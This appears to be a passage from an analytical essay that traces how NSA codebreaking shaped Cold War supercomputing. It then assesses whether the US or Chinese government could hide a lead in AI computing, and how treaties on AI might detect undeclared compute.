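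The Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories also had more influence than the codebreakers over what counted as a supercomputer. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories*, concluded that they did much to establish the word's usual meaning, the fastest machine available for floating-point arithmetic, which handles the very large and very small numbers used in physics. The industry therefore competed on floating-point speed, which was not the codebreakers' main concern, and the codebreakers got what they needed as additions, such as Harvest's streaming unit.

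MacKenzie also found that the laboratories had much less influence on particular design features. One reason may be that people within a large laboratory wanted different things. *Purchasing Power* (Cameron, 2017) describes how, when Los Alamos looked for a new supercomputer in the mid-1960s, its computing experts and the scientists who used the machines fought over what the laboratory needed. People there later remembered the episode as a smooth change of supplier.

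In the 1980s another part of the government, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, took the lead in paying for new computer designs. It spent over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on a program that covered AI, electronic components and parallel computers. Some of the money went to Thinking Machines for what became the CM-5. The NSA's best-known parallel computer, Frostburg, was a CM-5.

Machine counts do not show who bought the most. Los Alamos installed 100 supercomputers between 1952 and 2014, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *100 supercomputers later, Los Alamos still supports national security mission* (2014). In 1968 the NSA had more than 100 computers at one time, but many were ordinary commercial models. A proper comparison would need yearly spending on the fastest machines alone, which the NSA has never published.

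The NSA was the dominant buyer of special-purpose codebreaking devices, and usually their only customer. For general-purpose computers, "dominant buyer" is roughly right for a few years in the mid-1950s. After that the NSA was one of several large government customers. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, by the agency's own historian, Johnson (1998), says that by the 1970s the NSA was "no longer making computer history" because new ideas were coming from too many other places.

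Codebreaking influenced computing more through the people who had worked on it than through orders for machines. Like the founders of ERA and Control Data, Ralph Palmer, the engineer who led IBM's move into electronic computers, had worked on the Navy's codebreaking machines during the war. The Navy also accidentally helped bring about ENIAC. The Army had first chosen NCR to build its ballistics computer and rejected the University of Pennsylvania's proposal, but it changed its mind after the Navy took over NCR's engineers to build codebreaking machines.

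### What outsiders knew

The NSA's general purpose became public early. In the summer of 1960 two of its cryptologists, William Martin and Bernon Mitchell, defected to the Soviet Union. That September they told a press conference in Moscow that the agency was reading the codes of more than forty countries, including American allies. Two years later IBM's engineers published Harvest's design in their book on Stretch, without explaining why the customer wanted such a machine. A reader who knew of both could probably have guessed what the machine was for. David Kahn's *The Codebreakers* included a chapter on the agency in 1967, and James Bamford published a full book about it, *The Puzzle Palace*, in 1982.

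Reporters uncovered some specific uses in between. In 1973 Tad Szulc published an exposé focused on the agency's ability to search huge numbers of commercial messages for words on a list. Johnson calls the article "twisted", but confirms that two Univac computers did this work. In 1975 newspapers revealed that the agency had read South Vietnam's diplomatic messages during the 1972 peace negotiations. That October the agency's director, Lew Allen, testified publicly before a Senate committee and used examples from the Second World War, such as the Battle of Midway, to show the value of codebreaking.

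Allen's choice shows what the agency would and would not disclose. By the mid-1970s an attentive reader knew that the NSA used computers to break codes and search messages, and could buy many of the same models. But the reader did not know which current ciphers the agency could break, and the public still has only a rough idea of its success against the main Soviet systems. The agency thus hid its codebreaking results far better than it hid its hardware. China did the opposite in 2021, when scientists published their work on the Sunway in detail while its builders withheld its TOP500 score.

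During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park used Colossus, an electronic machine, to attack a German teleprinter cipher. The National Research Council considers it arguably the first working modern electronic computer, since its users could in principle have applied it to other problems. The British government kept its existence secret until the 1970s, and for three decades ENIAC was credited as the first.

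Britain could keep Colossus secret because Post Office engineers built it and no company sold a version of it. Atlas was secret too, but ERA had a business to run and announced a commercial version, the 1101, within a year. Britain also kept its wider work on German ciphers secret. Thousands of people had taken part, yet the public learned almost nothing about it for about thirty years. In the United States, a public inquiry into Pearl Harbor had revealed some codebreaking against Japan, but only for 1940 and 1941.

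This secrecy worked better on the American public than on the Soviet Union, from which the NSA most needed to hide its successes. In the 1940s William Weisband, a Soviet agent, worked inside the US Army's codebreaking office. Martin and Mitchell took what they knew to Moscow. In 1980 Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee who had written the agency's manual on Soviet cipher systems, walked into the Soviet embassy to sell secrets.

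The agency could also hide a large project from most of the government. In the late 1970s its director, Bobby Inman, started Bauded Signals Upgrade, a program to collect and attack signals that carried text as streams of pulses. The Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, spread the money across the Pentagon's budget to keep it out of the codebreaking budget. The office in charge looked like an ordinary research division, and the military's own signals intelligence commands were not told everything about the program. It grew so large that its manager eventually had to tell some staff of the two congressional intelligence committees about it.

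### Thirty years outside the main Soviet ciphers

In 1948 the Soviet Union changed many of its ciphers and procedures, and American and British codebreakers lost access to its high-level messages. The NSA took almost thirty years to solve such systems again, according to the historian Matthew Aid's commentary in the National Security Archive's *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* (2008). Atlas, Sled, Harvest and the Control Data supercomputers entered service during those years, so the agency's largest known leads in computing coincided with its longest failure against its most important target. The machines may have shortened that failure, but they did not end it quickly.

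In the 1950s the agency's advisers argued about how much computers could achieve against the main Soviet systems. In 1956 Jack Holtwick, a Navy captain who had worked on codebreaking machines before the war, recommended a massive computer attack on them, at about $5 million a year for the computer alone. A panel under William Baker of Bell Laboratories expected little success in the long run, but advised the agency to keep enough people on the problem to exploit occasional Soviet mistakes. The panel's prediction proved mostly right for the next twenty years.

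Mistakes had also made the Venona decryptions possible. In 1943 Army codebreakers punched the beginnings and endings of about 5,000 Soviet cables onto cards and used machines to look for overlaps among some 12.5 million possible pairs. Without the machines they might never have noticed that the Soviets had reused pages of their one-time pads, but no machine could have decrypted the cables if the Soviets had used each page only once.

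Even then, the overlaps gave them only code numbers, whose meanings they had to work out. Theft and luck helped. Finnish troops had captured part of a charred codebook from a Soviet consulate in 1941. In 1944 FBI agents burgled a Soviet trading company in New York and took messages in both plain and enciphered form. A Soviet cipher clerk who defected in Ottawa in 1945 explained how his colleagues used the system. Even with this help, each translation took about a year of one person's work.

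The Korean War showed that extra computing power is no use when the other side makes no such mistakes. American codebreakers read North Korean messages with considerable success for the first year. In the summer of 1951 the North Koreans switched to one-time pads. Atlas had been running for half a year by then, but it could not help against pads that nobody reused. For the rest of the war the Americans depended on low-level voice messages and traffic analysis.

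The agency regained some access to high-level Soviet messages in the late 1970s. The order of events makes it doubtful that this was due to the Cray-1, which replaced Harvest at about the same time. In 1976 a committee under William Perry, a future Secretary of Defense, studied the agency's codebreaking and reported that the United States was on the "threshold" of a success comparable with those of the Second World War. It considered the new cipher machines no harder to break, relative to the tools of the day, than Enigma had been. The committee then asked for more staff, more intercepts, more computers and a Cray-1.

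The optimism therefore came before the Cray. By then Soviet operators had made mistakes that helped the NSA reconstruct parts of some military cipher systems, and by 1977 the agency was apparently reading some of the messages between Moscow and its embassy in Washington. If the first Cray-1 arrived around 1978, it could not have produced those early results. It may still have been very valuable, by making a method that had worked slowly on a few messages fast enough to be useful. Johnson dates the purchase to 1976, which would fit an order that followed the committee's advice.

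Perry's committee was not neutral, since its seven members included the presidents of two electronics companies and a vice president of a third, all of which could gain from higher spending. Still, the agency took the forecast seriously enough to test it in an unusual way. For Bauded Signals Upgrade, the agency's head of research, James Boone, proposed to "plan for success". The agency would assume that its codebreakers would solve a difficult system and start building the equipment at once, instead of waiting for them to succeed and then spending years building it.

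Most people involved thought it was the best-managed project in the agency's history, but it did not give the codebreakers the result it was built for. One senior official said: "The operation was successful, but the patient died." John Devine, who ran the project, estimated that only 5% of the money was wasted, on certain special-purpose processors, because the rest modernized the agency's signals collection. But those processors were probably the hardware meant for the codebreaking itself. The agency had money, good management and machines ready in advance, but it failed because it had no codebreaking solution to run on them.

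Computers probably contributed more against easier targets. In 1979 a panel led by Arthur Hausman, president of the tape-recorder company Ampex, judged that the NSA's codebreaking against countries other than the main Communist powers was at an all-time peak. These countries often used weaker ciphers, and once the agency had solved one, faster machines let it read more of the traffic. The censored record does not show how much of the peak was due to computers rather than codebreakers.

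Much of the most valuable intelligence on the Soviet Union did not depend on breaking ciphers. The NSA tracked submarines, located missile sites and recorded the signals that test missiles sent to the ground. In 1962 it followed the Soviet ships carrying troops and weapons to Cuba, though it gave no warning of the nuclear missiles. Aid concluded in *The National Security Agency and the Cold War* that signals intelligence was essential to American knowledge of the Soviet Union, even though the NSA often could not break the most important ciphers. By the early 1960s the agency was collecting more than its computers could handle and filling warehouses with unprocessed magnetic tapes.

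### Few customers and willing suppliers

The NSA's early leads depended on a market so small that one agency's order mattered. American companies began to produce computers in volume in 1953, but the production runs were only 20 machines for the ERA 1103 and 19 for the IBM 701. An agency that wanted a single unusual machine and would pay for its development could get the attention of a company's best engineers. The largest leads came from tasks that the market did not serve at all, such as comparing streams of text at high speed. The agency also needed a supplier that was willing and able to do the work. NCR no longer wanted it after the war, and Raytheon was unable to do it on Nomad.

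Codebreakers could take a new computer earlier than most companies, which would not buy one until somebody had written software for it. The National Research Council points out that defense users often had secret programs that changed quickly and ran on custom equipment, so they wrote their own software and did not mind if the manufacturer had none. Some of the software that government users had paid for later became public, which made supercomputers more attractive to companies.

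The same conditions kept most of the leads short. To earn back what they had spent, suppliers used what they had learned in other products they sold. Stretch was a commercial disappointment for IBM, but the company used Stretch's transistor circuits in the 7090 and many of its other ideas in the highly profitable System/360 family of computers. The Council describes a regular pattern in which technology from government supercomputers reached ordinary commercial machines a generation or two later.

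The small market also made suppliers fragile. IBM gave up supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and Control Data closed its supercomputer business in 1989. The NSA could have built more of its machines itself, as Britain had done with Colossus, but it would have had to find all the engineers and pay all the costs. It turned to companies instead, and by 1979 Hausman's panel was warning that the agency relied too heavily on them for its most sensitive codebreaking machines.

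## Could a government hold a hidden lead in AI computing today?

In 2019 the world's most powerful AI supercomputer was Summit, the US government's scientific machine that led the TOP500 when China withdrew its two entries that year. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips that Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus was more than 50 times as powerful as Summit.

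### What the companies own

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public data on about 500 machines. Companies owned about 40% of the computing capacity in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public-sector ones 1.9-fold, rates that open an eightfold gap in six years. But the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of existing AI supercomputer capacity, and a secret government machine would not appear in it.

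Epoch AI, a research organization, bases its estimates on chip sales instead of known machines, so they cover much more hardware. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. Epoch AI does not list governments separately, and it groups the American national laboratories with dozens of smaller cloud companies as "other" owners. About 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to projects that foreign governments supported, but companies appear to own most of that hardware too. Governments therefore probably own only a small part of the 29% that the five companies do not own.

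Epoch AI measures a site's computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could carry out the same number of 8-bit operations per second. The largest site in its newest ranking is Colossus 2, also in Memphis and owned by SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, with 1.475 million. Oracle's site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has 1.019 million, and Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 818,000. By May 2026, capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

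The declared government machines are small compared with Colossus 2. El Capitan, the fastest American one in the TOP500, has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at this kind of arithmetic, which gives it about 3% of Colossus 2's capacity. LineShine, China's fastest declared machine, has less than 1%. In October 2025 the US Energy Department announced plans for a larger AI machine, Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. It would have about a sixth of Colossus 2's capacity.

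### The cost of matching Colossus 2

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts of electricity, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. To match xAI's Colossus 2 data center, a government would need 1.475 million H100s, which would draw about 1,900 megawatts at that rate.

A government would need fewer chips if they were Blackwells, the type used in Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the site had computing power equivalent to an estimated 1.112 million H100s in August 2026. Its computing equipment could draw 946 megawatts, and the whole site had cost about $35.8 billion. The owner's filings suggest that the site held about 440,000 chips. For each chip, that works out to the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, about $81,000 in total site costs and 2.15 kilowatts for computing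 equipment.

Colossus 2 has since grown by a third. At the August rates, matching it now would take about 580,000 chips, 1,250 megawatts and $47 billion. Cooling and other overheads would raise the power needed to between 1,500 and 1,900 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 for the city of San Diego. These figures are approximate because Epoch AI works largely from satellite pictures, permits and company filings. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) states that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

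Other chips cost more and use more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) covers the largest site that runs on a cloud company's own chip, Amazon's Trainium2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) covers a site in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. Scaling each site up to the capacity of Colossus 2 gives these rough totals.

| Chips | Site behind the estimate | Power for computing | Cost |
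|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | Colossus 2 | 1,250 megawatts | $47 billion |
| Amazon Trainium2 | New Carlisle | 1,900 megawatts | $71 billion |
| Huawei Ascend | Horinger | 3,100 megawatts | $117 billion |

Even the cheapest of these would cost more than half of the $81.9 billion that the US administration requested for its National Intelligence Program for fiscal year 2026. The first stage of Colossus 2, which started up in October 2025 with 278,000 H100-equivalents, cost about $9 billion, the same as the spy agencies' secret request for AI chips. That request would therefore buy about a fifth of the present site, not counting the extra cost of a building for classified work.

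A secret builder would also have to keep up with AI companies. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, and a large site can take nearly two years to build. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* forecasts a pause, with nothing much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. But Meta's Hyperion site should reach about 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, so a government that started building now would need at least 2.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2 to be ahead when it finished. One site might not be enough, because a company can use several. Anthropic, for instance, uses part of Colossus 2 as well as New Carlisle.

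### The United States

An American agency could try to get this much computing power by secretly buying ordinary chips, having its own chips made, taking over companies' computing capacity, or doing secret work in publicly known data centers.

To buy chips secretly, a government would need a supplier willing to hide its name. That is easy enough to arrange. Cray Research, for example, once listed some of its customers only as "agencies" of the Defense Department. Hiding a large number of chips is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.12 million went to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these too, leaving about a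 million chips unaccounted for worldwide.

A million chips would be enough for a second Colossus 2, so sales records alone cannot rule out a secret one. But a single buyer would have to hold more than half of the missing chips. Nvidia, the factories that make its chips, the server assemblers, the builders and a power company would all have to handle the order. Congress would have to provide $47 billion, about 4% of the defense bill. In the late 1970s Harold Brown spread the cost of Bauded Signals Upgrade across the Pentagon's budget, but in 2026 officials told reporters about a secret request for chips only a fifth as large as this one.

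The Chinese government might find out about a secret American lead before the American public does, as the Soviet Union did with some of the NSA's secrets. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an investigation into the security of leading American AI work, warns that American data centers rely on Chinese factories for key components, many of which an adversary could compromise.

An agency that designed its own chips could avoid Nvidia but not the rest of the supply chain. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build a covert factory for such chips today. The agency would have to buy from the same few companies as everyone else, and also pay for the design and the software. Amazon can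 spread those costs over a very large cloud business, yet its New Carlisle data center cost about 50% more than Colossus 2 for the same capacity, partly because Trainium2 is an older chip.

The closest Cold War case is Harvest, which was worth building because no commercial machine did its job well. AI companies already pay for chips that do what an agency would want, so a custom design would have to be much better than theirs to justify the delay.

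Taking over commercial capacity would be faster, since the chips are already running. Poulson's *'Your AI is Your Rifle'* describes how American agencies already rent computers from the large cloud companies through contracts such as the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the president put the government's orders ahead of a company's other orders. During the Second World War the Navy went further, taking over NCR's engineers to build codebreaking machines. Any capacity the government took over would add to its own and reduce the company's by the same amount. If an agency took half of Colossus 2, it would have as much of the site as all its other users combined.

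But those other users would notice. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the chips they use, and losing half of them would visibly affect either one's products. The company's employees and investors would ask questions too. A smaller share under an ordinary-looking contract would attract much less attention.

Secret work in a known data center is the easiest of the four to hide. The agency would need cleared staff, a separate network and a dull explanation for the project. Outsiders could learn where the building was, roughly how many chips it held and how much power it could draw, but not what the chips were computing. Large sites run many jobs at once and usually draw 60 to 80% of their power capacity, so adding a customer would not necessarily change anything visible from outside. The NSA did much the same with Harvest, keeping its results secret although the computer's design had been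 published.

The agency would still need a big enough building. It could hide a modest AI project inside a machine like El Capitan, but a project to rival the companies' would have to run at the companies' own sites. An American government could hide what it does with large-scale computing far more easily than the computing itself.

### China

China's government has more power over its companies than the US government has over American ones, but it has far fewer good chips. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million chips to China, not counting smuggled ones. Even in one place, those chips would have less computing power than Colossus 2. The Horinger site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, and Alibaba's larger site at Zhangbei has about 130,000, or 9% of Colossus 2.

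A secret purchase would mean smuggling, which the NSA never had to consider because it could order from any American manufacturer. Bloomberg's reporters found plans for 39 data centers with about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, most of the chips intended for a single site in Xinjiang, according to 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The reporters relied on official investment documents, tenders and filings, which cannot prove that the builders got the chips. But even plans that seemed to depend on evading American export rules left records that reporters could find. All 39 sites together would have had about 8% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

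Chinese-made chips are easier to keep secret. The undeclared Sunway and Tianhe supercomputers, for example, stayed secret for a few months. But matching Colossus 2 would take 18 sites like Horinger, and Chinese factories cannot make enough fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

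Washington could change this by allowing more exports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would have twice the capacity of Colossus 2. The United States would know how many chips it had sold, but not necessarily where they all went.

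China's advantage is that it can more easily commandeer computing capacity its companies already have. Strider (2025), a company that sells intelligence about China, describes a state-directed campaign that ties commercial AI to military modernization. Strider has a business interest in describing China this way, but Beijing could certainly order a company like Huawei to set aside a building, and the company would be less free than an American one to refuse or complain in public. The nearest Cold War parallel is ERA, a "captive corporation" whose Navy supervisors worked in the same building.

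A government could also do secret work at known sites, of which there are plenty. In *More than Meets the AI*, Hanso (2025) describes a state program to build up a national computing network and counts 14 national supercomputing centers and 633 large data centers in China in 2023. Outsiders can learn a lot about such sites. Epoch AI's analysts identified which halls at Horinger were running by the colored smears that spinning fans leave in satellite pictures, vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked out front. They used a local government announcement to help estimate the next hall's opening date. They could not have learned from any of this whose programs the chips were running.

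Some suspicions concern sites that outsiders cannot inspect. Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a military complex under construction near Beijing could hide an AI data center, but reports no public evidence of one. The Chinese government could probably hide a larger share of its country's AI computing than the US government could, but China's total is much smaller. China had about 15% of the capacity in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, compared with about 75% for the United States.

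### Why treaties depend on the answer

Some researchers fear that companies will build AI that people cannot control, and they want governments to agree on limits. A government might break such an agreement if it suspected a rival of secretly training a more powerful model. Teague (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, calls detecting undeclared "dark compute" a critical challenge for these agreements.

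*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Other proposals would set the ban as high as 10²⁷ operations.

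How much hidden computing would matter depends heavily on this choice. An H100 can carry out about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, and a training run might achieve 30% of that. The table shows how long secret sites of different sizes would need to reach each limit.

| Size of the site in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
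| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 39 days | 106 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 4 days | 11 years |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 9 hours | 13 months |
| 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) | 1,250 megawatts | 38 minutes | 26 days |

A government could therefore break the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft by running about $31 million worth of chips for a little over a month. A hidden stock that led the world would have to be more than a thousand times as large, so evidence that nobody has a secret equivalent of Colossus 2 does little to reassure a government deciding whether to trust a treaty with a low limit.

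### Searching for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to reveal most AI computing sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. The cooling equipment makes these sites recognizable. A facility of that size can fit into 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or other large cooling equipment normally found on much bigger buildings. A site with about 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits entirely inside a 12-meter container.

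Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold rests on one study, in which an image-recognition program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But if a government deliberately hid its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out one with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult to hide.

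Records of electricity use have similar limits. The world has between 335 and 1,325 known data centers above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. But millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power as a 100-kilowatt site. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories draw steady power day and night, as AI sites do. Inspectors would need the local power company's help, which a government hiding a site could block.

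Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its catalog, which is built from public evidence, included 44% of global AI computing capacity by September 2026. Epoch AI believes it has found most of the record-holding sites. It finds candidates through sources such as company announcements, news reports and social media, so it is much less likely to notice a site whose owner has reason to keep it secret.

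For these reasons Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. The chips come from a few factories, so inspectors could count them there and follow each one to a monitored site. Searching for buildings will also become less useful as developers learn to train one model across many locations. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes such a network, with 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable between its sites. A secret version could consist of many sites, each too small to stand out.

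Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident that tracking would work for new chips, because governments could stop production altogether if they had to. Tracking would not find chips that companies have already sold, so a government that planned to cheat could set some aside before signing an agreement.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine six kinds of evidence in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such a system. For now, a government could probably get around the technical parts, which still need a lot of research. Whistleblower programs could start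 sooner, but their success would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal they were.

Military and intelligence sites are the hardest to check. Scher and colleagues accept that a state may be unable to gather intelligence on activity inside a rival's military facilities. Their draft relies partly on challenge inspections modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand an inspection of any facility or location that another member controls. Under the draft, a state would have five days to explain itself after a complaint before the dispute went further. That might be enough time to move a container full of chips, but not a 100-megawatt site. Even with such a clause, it could still be hard to get inspectors into a place like Fort Meade. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such questions of sovereignty out of their analysis.

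The draft would also protect people who reported a secret project. Codebreaking history suggests this could work, though not reliably. Britain's wartime codebreakers kept their secret for decades, but the Soviet Union repeatedly found informants inside American codebreaking. A treaty partner would need only one good informant to discover such a project, even if the public never found out.

### Could a smaller stock be enough?

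The best argument against a hidden lead is that a government would need more than half a million chips, tens of billions of dollars and as much power as a large city, while companies kept building at record speed. It would have to get these resources while keeping thousands of suppliers and employees quiet. In 2026, American spy agencies could not get enough of the newest chips even to run models that companies had already trained.

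The strongest counterargument is that raw computing capacity may matter less than what people can do with it. Better software keeps reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability. If it cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, a job that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need only about 11,000 in two years, which is close to the size at which sites start to escape detection by satellite. A government that obtained a leading model from a company could also skip most of the training and use its hidden chips to run or improve the model.

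Better software would normally help companies too, and they would run it on far more chips. An agency with a small hidden stock of chips could lead only if it had a method that companies lacked and could keep that method secret. That seems unlikely at the moment. Even in cryptography, which the NSA has studied for decades, companies seem to have surprised the agency in 2026.

A treaty that barred companies from training models with more than 10²⁴ operations would weaken this objection, because they could not use a better method at full scale. A secret site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass that limit in nine hours, and in a year it could train a model with about a thousand times as much computing as any legal one. Such a site has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which is far too little for a lead today, but it could put its owner ahead of everyone who kept to the treaty.
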